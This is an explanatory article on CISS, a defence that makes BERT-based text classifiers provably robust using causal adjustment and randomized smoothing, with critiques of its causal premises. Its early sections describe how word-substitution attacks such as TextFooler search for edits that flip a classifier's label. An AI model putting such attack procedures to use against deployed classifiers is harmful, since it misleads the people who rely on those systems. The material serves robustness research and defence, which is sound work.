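# Causal intervention by latent-space smoothing for robust text classification

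## Text classifiers, adversarial edits and the do-operator

Causal intervention by latent-space smoothing is a method for making text classifiers harder to fool. A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Small changes of wording that a human reader would barely notice can flip its output. The method turns the text into a vector of numbers, adds random noise to that vector many times, and combines the predictions. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed its main form, CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. They argue that the averaging estimates a causal quantity, and that a classifier built on this quantity resists attack.

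### Classifiers and the edits that fool them

The classifiers are neural networks that represent each word as a vector, pass the vectors through layers of arithmetic, and output a probability for each label. Training adjusts the coefficients in those layers until the network gives high probability to the correct labels of many example texts. The network thus learns an estimate of $p(y|x)$, the observational distribution, which describes how often label $y$ goes with text $x$ in the data as collected. The usual test bed is IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. BERT, a 2018 network already trained on large amounts of general text, correctly classifies about 92% of the IMDB test reviews after further training on the task.

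That accuracy is fragile. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". A normally trained network, smaller than BERT, correctly classified the review as negative. Changing only "found" to "discovered" made the same network classify it as positive.

An adversarial edit to a text makes the classifier switch to a wrong label without changing the correct one. Researchers have studied synonym substitution most. An attacker can also insert material (such as repeated words or an irrelevant sentence), delete or move words, or paraphrase a sentence into a different grammatical structure.

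Attackers find substitutions by automated search. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used attack that needs only the target's label probabilities. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how much the prediction changes, to rank the words by importance. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a separate similarity model, and tries the rest. If any of them flip the label, it keeps the one that stays closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's confidence and moves on to the next word. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by replacing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 words in a review of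 average length.

Jin and colleagues say a valid edit should keep the label people give the text, preserve its meaning, and read naturally. Real attacks probably do not meet these conditions. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) includes a successful attack on a Mel Gibson review that changes "a poor script" to "a short script" and says the acting "wasn't that tough" instead of "wasn't that bad". Most readers would probably still call the review negative, but the edit changes what it says about the script. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT, and estimated from their answers that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Some of the apparent fragility of classifiers therefore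 comes from attacks that change the text's meaning.

### The set of allowed edits, and two ways to score a defence

Proving that no edit can fool a classifier requires a definition of which edits count. The usual notation is $\mathbb{B}_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)$, the set of edited texts $\hat{x}$ that an attacker may submit in place of $x$. In principle it contains only texts that a human would label the same way as $x$. In practice, for word substitution, it comes from a table. Each word $x^i$ has a list $\mathbb{S}_{\mathrm{adv}}(x^i)$ of permitted replacements, and

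$$\mathbb{B}_{\mathrm{adv}}(x) = \{\hat{x} : \hat{x}^i \in \mathbb{S}_{\mathrm{adv}}(x^i) \text{ for every position } i\}.$$

Jia and colleagues filled their lists with up to eight nearest neighbours of each word, in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. Because the attacker can choose independently at every position, the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ permitted versions, too many to search exhaustively. Jia and colleagues found that treating all synonyms as a single word to avoid this problem would put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one class, because chains of neighbours connect them. That class includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

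A proof of robustness over $\mathbb{B}_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)$ covers only the swaps that the substitution table permits. If the table permits a swap that changes the meaning, a provably robust classifier must give both texts the same label, even though readers would notice the difference. The proof gives no guarantee against most insertions, deletions, reorderings and paraphrases, because they fall outside the table.

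Two scores are commonly used to estimate the share of texts on which no permitted edit succeeds. *Attacked accuracy* is the share of test texts that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack algorithm has run. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a proof shows that the classifier is right on every text in $\mathbb{B}_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)$. The true share lies between them. Attacked accuracy can be too high because the attack may miss an edit that works, and certified accuracy can be too low because the proof method may fail on a safe text.

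The results of Jia and colleagues for one small network on IMDB show how far apart the two can be. They attacked the network with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited reviews and repeatedly mutates and recombines them.

| Training method | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Adding randomly reworded copies of the training texts | 35.2% | 0.3% |
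| Interval bound propagation | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the network trained on reworded copies, the true figure could be between 0.3% and 35.2%. For the last network, the two scores are nearly equal, so little uncertainty remains, at least for this table of substitutions. This came with a drop in accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%.

Neither score is easy to compare across papers. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran the attack of Jin and colleagues against their own trained copy of BERT and measured an attacked accuracy of 20.1%, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported 13.6%. They also reran the interval method of Jia and colleagues with their own synonym lists and got a certified accuracy on IMDB of 79.74% instead of 74.2%. Comparisons between defences are most informative when they use the same attack, synonym lists and test texts.

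### Confounders and the do-operator

The causal terms are easiest to learn from an example that doesn't involve text. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, uses a 1986 comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, open surgery and the newer, less invasive percutaneous nephrolithotomy (PCNL). The figures give the share of patients whose treatment succeeded.

| | Open surgery | PCNL |
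|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

(Glymour's table has 235 for PCNL on small stones, but the percentage and the total both require 234.)

Surgery did better than PCNL on both small and large stones, but PCNL did better overall because doctors tended to choose it for small stones, which are easier to clear with either treatment. Stone size is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. A causal graph draws arrows from causes to effects, in this case size → treatment, size → success, and treatment → success. The overall success rates mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of having easier cases.

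To separate the two, Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* describes the world by a set of equations, one for each variable. Here one equation would determine the stone size from background factors, another the treatment from the size and other influences on the doctor, and a third the outcome from size, treatment and chance. The operator $do(x)$ replaces the equation for the treatment with a constant, say "surgery", and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrow from size to treatment on the graph. The *interventional distribution* $p(y|do(x))$ is the distribution of outcomes in this altered model. From it, a patient could learn how often surgery would succeed if everyone had it, whatever the size of their stones.

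Nobody ran that experiment, but the table is enough to calculate its result. Write $n$ for the confounder. The two distributions are

$$p(y|x) = \sum_n p(y|x,n)\,p(n|x), \qquad p(y|do(x)) = \sum_n p(y|x,n)\,p(n).$$

The second formula is *back-door adjustment*. Both formulas average the success rates for small and large stones, and only the weights differ. The observational average for surgery uses the mix of stones treated with surgery, 75% of them large. The adjusted average uses the mix among all 700 patients, 51% small and 49% large. For surgery this gives $0.51 \times 0.931 + 0.49 \times 0.730 \approx 0.83$, and for PCNL $0.51 \times 0.867 + 0.49 \times 0.688 \approx 0.78$. Lu (2023) gets the same values in *Causal Confirmation Measures*. By coincidence, the two treatments have almost exactly swapped their overall success rates, and surgery is now ahead, as it was within each group.

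Averaging over the wrong variable can introduce an error instead of removing one. Lu's example is a drug for high blood pressure. Patients on the drug can do worse than untreated patients in both the high-pressure and low-pressure groups, yet do better overall. This is the same pattern as in the kidney stone table, but here the overall comparison is the right one, because the drug works by lowering blood pressure, which moves patients from the high-pressure group to the low-pressure group. Comparing patients within each group leaves out that benefit but still counts the side effects.

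Pearl's *back-door criterion* tells the cases apart. A set of variables $S$ is suitable for adjustment if it meets two conditions:

1. No variable in $S$ is an effect of $X$, direct or indirect.
2. $S$ blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between $X$ and $Y$ that has an arrow pointing into $X$.

$S$ blocks a path if an arrow on the path starts at a variable in $S$. It also blocks a path if two of the path's arrows point to the same variable and $S$ contains neither that variable nor any of its effects. In the kidney stone example, the only back-door path is treatment ← size → success, and adjusting for size blocks it. Blood pressure fails the first condition because the drug changes it.

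The criterion is applied to the graph, which has to come from knowledge of the subject or from assumption. Pearl stresses that the strong claims in a graph are the missing arrows, each of which means that one thing has no direct influence on another, and that none of these claims can be tested on its own. The kidney-stone calculation also required someone to have recorded the size of the stones.

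Both requirements carry over to text. In 2016, Landeiro and Culotta applied back-door adjustment to text classifiers in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, using training data that recorded the confounder for every document (for film reviews, whether the film was a horror film). They used the formula to make predictions steadier and disclaimed any causal reading of it, arguing that using a certain word does not cause a text to have a certain label. Zhao and colleagues do read it causally. Their confounder is something like a reviewer's style, for which they have no measurements.

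### Randomized smoothing and the rival defences

"Causal intervention by latent-space smoothing for robust text classification" replaces measurements with noise, using *randomized smoothing*, a technique that earlier researchers had developed mainly for images. The technique makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and takes a vote or averages the probabilities. If an attacker shifts the input slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still mostly overlaps the original, so the vote cannot change much. If the winning label has a large enough lead, one can prove that no shift below a certain size will overturn it.

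The noise is easy to add to images, since a pixel value plus a small random number is still a pixel value. Words aren't numbers, so noise can't be added to them directly. CISS instead adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) in a latent space, which consists of the vectors that an encoder network $s(x)$ produces from texts.

Three other classifiers recur as points of comparison:

- **Plain BERT** is BERT trained on the labelled texts in the ordinary way, with no defence.
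- **IBP training**, the method of Jia and colleagues, uses interval bound propagation: it computes upper and lower limits on the network's output over all permitted substitutions at once, and trains the network to do well even at the worst limit. The limits become looser with every layer, and when Zhao and colleagues tried the method on BERT they got no usable certificate.
- **SAFER**, the method of Ye and colleagues, smooths the text itself. It replaces words at random with near-synonyms, classifies many such versions and takes the vote, which works with any classifier, BERT included.

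SAFER and CISS both use smoothing, but only CISS is claimed to perform a causal adjustment. Zhao and colleagues use Gaussian noise as the adjustment variable in the back-door formula, where the kidney-stone example used stone size. In that example $p(n)$ came from counts of real patients, whereas in CISS it is a bell curve that the designers chose. This leaves open whether estimating $p(y|do(x))$ makes a classifier harder to fool than estimating $p(y|x)$, and whether noise in a latent space estimates $p(y|do(x))$ at all.

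## The argument that confounding makes classifiers vulnerable

Zhao and colleagues blame the fragility of text classifiers on confounding. In their example, professional film critics use more jargon than other reviewers and also grade more harshly, so jargon correlates with negative labels even when it isn't critical of the film. A network that learns $p(y|x)$ will pick up this correlation because it lowers the training error, and perhaps also because jargon is easier to detect than an opinion. An attacker can then add jargon to a favourable review to push the network towards "negative".

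### The graph and the adjustment formula

The paper's causal graph has four variables: the text $X$, the label $Y$, the content $C$, and a confounder $N$, which stands for things like style that an attacker can change without changing the content. The arrows are $N \to X$, $N \to Y$ and $X \to C \to Y$. The text therefore affects the label only through its content, while the path $X \leftarrow N \to Y$ adds a correlation unrelated to content. $N$ meets Pearl's back-door criterion because it is not an effect of $X$ and blocks the only back-door path.

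The arrow from $X$ to $C$ is easy to get backwards. Zhao and colleagues compute content from the text, so the arrow runs $X \to C$. If $C$ meant what the writer had in mind before writing the text, the arrow would run $C \to X$. That would open a second back-door path, $X \leftarrow C \to Y$, which averaging over $N$ would not block.

With the arrows as Zhao and colleagues have them, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

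$$p(n,x,c,y) = p(n)\,p(x|n)\,p(c|x)\,p(y|c,n).$$

Setting the text from outside deletes the factor $p(x|n)$ and leaves the other three alone, a rule that Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, present as the truncated factorisation. Write $p^*$ for probabilities in the altered world. The derivation then takes five steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(y|do(x)) &= p^*(y|x) && (1)\\
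&= \int p^*(y,n|x)\,dn && (2)\\
&= \int p^*(y|x,n)\,p^*(n|x)\,dn && (3)\\
&= \int p^*(y|x,n)\,p^*(n)\,dn && (4)\\
&= \int p(y|x,n)\,p(n)\,dn && (5)
\end{aligned}
$$

1. In the altered world nothing influences the text, so observing $x$ and setting $x$ come to the same thing.
2. The probability of $y$ is the total over all values of the confounder.
3. This is the product rule of probability.
4. Without the arrow from $N$ to $X$, the text carries no information about $N$, so $p^*(n|x) = p^*(n)$.
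5. The intervention replaced only the equation for $X$. The confounder has the same distribution as before, and the label responds to text and confounder as before, so the asterisks can go.

To bring in the content, note that $p(y|x,n) = \int p(c|x)\,p(y|c,n)\,dc$, because the text acts on the label only through $C$. Substituting this gives the version that Zhao and colleagues build on, shown here above its observational counterpart:

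$$p(y|do(x)) = \iint p(c|x)\,p(y|c,n)\,p(n)\,dc\,dn,$$
$$p(y|x) = \iint p(c|x)\,p(y|c,n)\,p(n|x)\,dc\,dn.$$

As in the kidney stone example, only the weights differ. $p(n|x)$ is the probability that a reviewer of type $n$ wrote the text $x$, and $p(n)$ is the share of such reviewers in the whole population. In CISS, $p(c|x)$ puts all its probability on the encoder's output $s(x)$, so the integral over $c$ disappears. CISS also uses Gaussian noise in place of $N$.

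### The jargon example in numbers

Suppose, as an invented example, that professionals write 30% of reviews. For a review with particular favourable content, professionals would choose a positive label 40% of the time and casual reviewers 90% of the time. The plain version of the review looks like the work of a casual reviewer, with $p(\text{professional}|x) = 0.1$. The attacker adds jargon, which raises that probability to 0.9.

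| Version | $p(\text{positive}\mid x)$ | $p(\text{positive}\mid do(x))$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.85$ | $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.75$ |
| With jargon | $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ | $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.75$ |

The observational prediction drops below one half and the label flips. The interventional prediction stays where it was.

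This protection lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. Suppose that all reviews with this content come in one of the two versions, and that professionals write 30% of them too. The numbers then imply that a quarter contain jargon. A classifier using $p(y|x)$ calls the plain ones positive and the others negative, and is right on $0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.55 = 77.5\%$. A classifier using $p(y|do(x))$ calls them all positive and is right on 75%. If an attacker adds jargon wherever doing so causes an error, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 13.75%, since it is right only on the negative reviews that already had jargon, and the second's stays at 75%.

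So $p(y|x)$ is the better predictor as long as the link between reviewers, jargon and grades holds. Landeiro and Culotta similarly say that a confounder should do little harm to accuracy if its influence is the same in training and in use. Adjustment helps only if someone or something breaks the link.

### The premise about content

The example worked because the added jargon changed only $p(n|x)$. In the content version of the formula, $p(y|do(x))$ is guaranteed to stay the same under an edit only if $p(c|x)$ does. This requires that the edit leave the content unchanged and that the model be able to recover the same content from the edited text.

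The judgements collected by Hauser and colleagues suggest that real attacks often fail the first condition. The second condition concerns the network, and causal theory cannot guarantee that it holds. Suppose the encoder wrongly represents the jargon-filled review as lukewarm, and that professionals label lukewarm reviews positive 20% of the time and casual reviewers 50%. The adjusted prediction is then $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.41$, and the label flips even though the averaging over reviewers was correct.

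The robustness also comes more from the premise that the content stays fixed than from the adjustment. Under that premise, jargon can't change the prediction as long as the weights on the two kinds of reviewer don't depend on the text. Equal weights, for example, would give $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.65$ for both versions. A classifier that learned $p(y|c)$ and never considered reviewers would also be immune. The back-door formula adds a reason to choose the population's weights, which make the answer correct for the population.

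Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, made the confounding argument for images a year before CISS, and they state the premise openly. A valid attack may not change the semantic structure of an image, so for any permitted change $\delta$,

$$P(Y|do(X=x+\delta)) = P(Y|do(X=x)).$$

"Causal intervention by latent-space smoothing for robust text classification" defines the confounding effect as the difference between $P(Y|X)$ and $P(Y|do(X))$. An attack cannot change $P(Y|do(X))$, so its effect must come from the difference, and the paper concludes that attackers exploit confounding. This argument is nearly circular because the definition, applied to a trained network, counts every wrong response to a harmless edit as confounding, including errors that come from too little data or an odd bend in the network's decision boundary. For example, changing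 "found" to "discovered" turned a negative review positive. A group of generous reviewers who like the word "discovered" may explain this, but the argument doesn't show that such a group existed.

### Whether the text causes the label

The expression $p(y|do(x))$ is interesting only if changing the text can change the label, an idea Landeiro and Culotta called "strange to assert". The objection is even stronger for some datasets, because their labels existed before the text.

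Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, classify language tasks by whether the text or the label came first when the data were collected. If annotators read a text and then label it, the text causes the label. If the label is the state of mind that led an author to write the text, the label causes the text, and they call the task anticausal. The same task can be of either type, since a message's intent is a cause if the writer declares it before writing and an effect if other people annotate it afterwards. They class sentiment classification of reviews as anticausal because the sentiment made the author write the review.

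As Jin and colleagues note in a footnote, manipulating an effect does not change its cause. If the label causes the text, then $p(y|do(x)) = p(y)$ for every text. Half the reviews in IMDB are positive, so a perfect estimate of the interventional distribution would give every review a 0.5 probability of being positive. No attack could change that estimate, but it would be useless for classification. The averaging formula still produces different values for different texts in this case, so those values are not $p(y|do(x))$.

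In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to determine, review by review, whether the sentiment was fixed before the text was written. They scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5 and compared the reviewer's star rating with two averages. A rating near the mean of all the sentence scores suggests that the reviewer set out the good and bad points and then decided, so the text led to the rating. A rating near the mean of the scores for the most extreme sentence and the last one suggests a gut reaction that the text then justified. This second pattern comes from psychological experiments on how people remember experiences.

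Of 34,851 reviews from Yelp, which Zhao and colleagues also draw on, Lyu and colleagues classified 56% as text first and 44% as rating first. The split was 54 to 46 for Amazon reviews and 39 to 61 for app reviews. These shares are weak evidence, because Lyu and colleagues could not ask the reviewers and so had no correct answers to check against. A rule that carried no information about causal direction could also produce splits near one half. Still, there is no good reason to assume that every review in a dataset has the same direction.

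The graph of Zhao and colleagues fits a reviewer well if they write the text first, weigh it up, and then grade it with a professional's severity. It fits less well if the reviewer settled on the grade before writing, because then there is no arrow from text to label. It also doesn't fit if the labels come from independent readers. These readers respond to the text, but the author's severity can affect their judgement only through it. The arrow from $N$ to $Y$ is then missing, so there is no confounding and $p(y|do(x))$ equals $p(y|x)$. This case matters because readers' labels are the ones an adversarial edit has to preserve.

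*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) avoids the difficulty by intervening instead on a property $Z$ that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre. If $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed had $Z$ been $z$, a predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* when $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$. For example, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a review should not change the predicted star rating. This requirement makes sense whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and star ratings are the paper's example of a label that causes the text.

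The causal direction still determines how to train such a predictor. Nobody can observe the same review under two genres, so Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data:

- If the text causes the label and a confounder links $Z$ to $Y$, the predictions must be independent of $Z$. Reviews of horror films and of other films would get the same spread of predictions.
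- If the label causes the text, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label. Positive reviews of horror films would get the same spread as other positive reviews, and likewise for negative ones.

The two conditions are generally incompatible. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one or the other. In one experiment on Amazon clothing reviews, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a signal correlated with the star rating, which makes the label the cause of the text. Switching the signal changed 1.4% of predicted labels under the matching penalty and at least 2.8% under the mismatched one. In a second experiment, the label was a product category and the unwanted property was sentiment. The mismatched penalty made BERT more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was when trained without a penalty.

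CISS uses neither penalty, so these results don't count directly against it, but they do show that a remedy can do harm if it assumes the wrong causal direction. Veitch and colleagues also prove that the best invariant predictor in training remains the best one under certain changes in the spurious correlation. When text causes label and there is a confounder, as in Zhao and colleagues' graph, the proof also assumes that the effects of content and confounder on the label add up without interacting. Critics could not, for example, be especially harsh on comedies.

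### Whether fragile features are confounded features

Even with the right graph, confounding might explain only some of the errors that attackers find. Zhao and colleagues cite Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, for the claim that classifiers learn patterns that predict well and break easily. Ilyas and colleagues worked with images and labels $y = \pm 1$. They call a numerical feature $f$ of the input *useful* if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. A *robustly useful* feature still correlates after the worst permitted change to each input:

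$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

To show that such features matter, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each one imperceptibly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled throughout. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly when the new classes were chosen at random. When each class was always changed to the same wrong class, so that the visible object was consistently paired with the wrong label, the figure was 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of unaltered images.

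This supports half of the confounding argument, that ordinary training rewards fragile correlations, but it doesn't show where those correlations come from. A feature is useful in this sense if it correlates with the label, and a fragile feature could do so because it is an effect of the class itself, as fine fur texture is an effect of being a cat. That correlation needs no third variable, and adjusting for one would not remove the feature. Tang and colleagues postulate that non-robust features are confounding effects. Their demonstration uses artificial images in which shapes determine the class and coloured blocks only correlate with it. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly altered the blocks. This shows that attackers will use a confounder if there is one, but not that non-robust features are confounding effects in general.

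Some attacks use no feature of the data at all. Ilyas and colleagues concede this in a footnote, citing a construction by Preetum Nakkiran. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common such attacks are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an altered image also changed the copies' output, the attack had exploited a pattern in the data that all the networks had learned. If the copies barely reacted, it had exploited a flaw in that one network, which they call an adversarial bug. In 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at the smallest attack strength, the copies' output moved by less than a tenth of the usual gap between the two classes. At eight times that strength, the share fell to 0.2%. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment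 with alterations designed not to affect the copies, the new networks did no better than guessing, with accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%.

Bugs therefore account for many of the weakest attacks and hardly any strong ones, at least for images. A confounder in the data cannot explain these bugs, since all the copies had the same data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the feature account on different grounds. It argues that a truly useful feature should help across different ways of learning, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested only supervised image classification.

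There is also evidence that spurious correlations can *help* against attack. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) examined twenty image classifiers trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training). Across five benchmarks, these classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained ones did. A simple linear model suggests why: if the attacker has a limited total budget for changes, a classifier that uses both the background and the object forces the attacker to split the budget between them. When the correlation between background and class persisted in the test data, a stronger correlation meant higher accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues call the claim that adversarial weakness is rooted in spurious correlations "incomplete", though they allow that the harmful correlations may differ from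 those they studied. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports exceptions to the trade-off at smaller attack budgets.

The equivalent of a background in a film review might be an actor's name. A name has no synonyms, so relying on "Adam Sandler" doesn't make a classifier vulnerable to an attacker who can only substitute synonyms. Adjusting for that confounder would reduce accuracy and might remove a feature that makes the prediction more stable. This is why the definition of $N$ has to include "manipulable under attack", and why the right $N$ depends on the attacker as well as the data.

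### Using the formula for prediction only

Defenders of the method can drop the causal interpretation and keep the formula, as Landeiro and Culotta do. Then $\int p(y|x,n)\,p(n)\,dn$ predicts the label while ignoring what the text reveals about the confounder. The jargon calculation still holds without assuming that texts cause labels, and the objection about causal direction no longer applies.

However, the calculation assumed that jargon makes no difference once the kind of reviewer is known. This holds in the graph of Zhao and colleagues, where the label depends on the text only through its content, but it may fail if the label comes before the text. Suppose professionals use jargon in 80% of their negative reviews and 40% of their positive ones. Jargon is then a sign of a negative label even among professionals, and adding it lowers $p(\text{positive}|x,\text{professional})$ from 0.67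 to 0.25. With casual reviewers still at 0.9, the adjusted prediction drops from 0.83 to about 0.70. This drop is smaller than the unadjusted prediction's fall from 0.85 to 0.45 and doesn't flip the label here, but adjustment no longer guarantees that adding jargon leaves the prediction unchanged.

Without the causal interpretation, the formula can be justified only by how accurately it predicts labels when the confounder's link to the label changes. Landeiro and Culotta could test this directly because their confounder was recorded.

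## How CISS smooths a text's representation and what it proves

CISS passes a text through three networks. The first is the encoder $s(x)$, for which Zhao and colleagues use a small convolutional network that computes its output from short runs of neighbouring words. CISS then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of that output. A second convolutional network, the decoder, converts the noisy vector into an input for BERT, the third network, which outputs a probability for each label.

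The encoder runs once per review. The decoder and BERT then run thousands of times, each time with fresh noise, and each run counts as one vote for the label with the highest probability. The label with the most votes is the prediction. If $n$ is the noise and $f$ is the decoder and BERT together, then $f_y(s(x)+n)$ is the probability that one run gives to label $y$.

Adding the noise directly to BERT's word vectors, without an encoder, would protect only against small changes to those vectors, and two synonyms can have vectors that are far apart. The attacker can also replace many words at once. If each replacement moves one word's vector by a distance of 1, replacing 100 words moves the text as a whole by $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Noise strong enough to cover that distance would probably obscure the words themselves. An encoder can learn to place all the permitted versions of a review close together,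 but proving that they are close is difficult because there are typically $10^{31}$ of them.

### Bounding the encoder's output

Interval bound propagation (IBP) supplies this proof. For each word, it finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the vectors of the word and its permitted replacements. Suppose "found" has the vector $(1, 2)$ and its only replacement, "discovered", has $(1.5, 1)$. The first coordinate then lies between 1 and 1.5, and the second between 1 and 2. These limits form a box that contains both vectors.

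The next step is to carry the limits through the network one layer at a time. In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. To find its largest possible value, take the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write this in terms of the midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ of the intervals:

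$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

Here $W$ is the table of weights, $b$ holds the constants, and $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. The linear layers are usually separated by simple functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. These functions never decrease as their input increases, so applying them to the two limits gives the new limits. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

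The limits are always valid but often too wide. In the example, if the two coordinates are $a$ and $b$, IBP gives the output $2a - b$ a range from 0 to 2, and the two words produce exactly those values. The output $2a + b$ is 4 for both words, but IBP gives a range from 3 to 5 because the box also contains the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1.5, 2)$, which don't correspond to any permitted word.

The excess width accumulates with depth. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each range from −1 to 1, one layer computes $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next layer adds the two results. The sum is $2a$, which lies between −2 and 2. IBP bounds each intermediate result between −2 and 2, and therefore bounds the sum between −4 and 4. It does not track that both results depend on the same $b$, so the $b$ terms cannot cancel.

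*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) calculates how fast IBP's overestimate grows for layers that only rotate their input at random. With $n$ numbers per layer, the true range of each output is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times as wide as the original range, no matter how many layers there are. IBP multiplies the width by that factor at every layer. For $n = 100$ and three layers, the true factor is about 8, and IBP gives about 508. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) also proves that the bounds loosen exponentially with depth in untrained linear networks.

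Training can counteract this. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained on their own interval bounds adapt until the bounds are fairly tight, as the small network of Jia and colleagues did on IMDB. But IBP training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which Mao and colleagues attribute to restrictions on the weights. They show that the bounds are exact only if the signs of the weights meet strict conditions. When two linear layers together map 100 inputs to 100 outputs, for example, exact bounds leave only 199 of the 10,000 coefficients in their combined effect free to take either sign.

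IBP's bounds loosen with depth, so Zhao and colleagues apply it only to the shallow encoder, which they build using Jia and colleagues' method. The decoder and BERT come after the noise is added, and a different kind of proof covers them.

### The smoothing theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that CISS relies on. Take any classifier that assigns labels to vectors, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a vector $z$ many times. Suppose that a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies gets label A and that no other label gets more than a share $p_B$. Then A also wins the vote at every vector whose distance from $z$ is less than

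$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.64$, because 95% of the curve lies below 1.64. Distance here means straight-line distance.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Suppose that 95% of the noisy copies of $z$ get label A, and an attacker moves $z$ by a distance $d$, which moves the cloud of copies with it. Nobody knows which regions get label B, so the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which label B's region contains only 5% of the original cloud but as much as possible of the shifted one.

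The shift raises the cloud's density by the largest factor at the points farthest in the direction of the shift. The worst case for A is therefore that B occupies everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Cohen and colleagues justify this step with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. To contain 5% of the original cloud, B's region must begin at a distance of $1.64\sigma$ from $z$. After the shift, the centre of the cloud is only $1.64\sigma - d$ from the boundary, and A gets a share of $\Phi(1.64 - d/\sigma)$. That share is above one half as long as $d$ is less than $1.64\sigma$, and any other arrangement of the labels would give A at least as large a share.

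Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because a classifier with this flat boundary would produce the same shares but change its answer just beyond $R$.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so the classifier applied after the noise is added can include BERT. One only needs to run it and count votes. The noise is also usually much larger than the moves it protects against. With 100 coordinates, a typical noise vector has a length of about $10\sigma$, while a vote share of 95% protects against moves of up to $1.64\sigma$.

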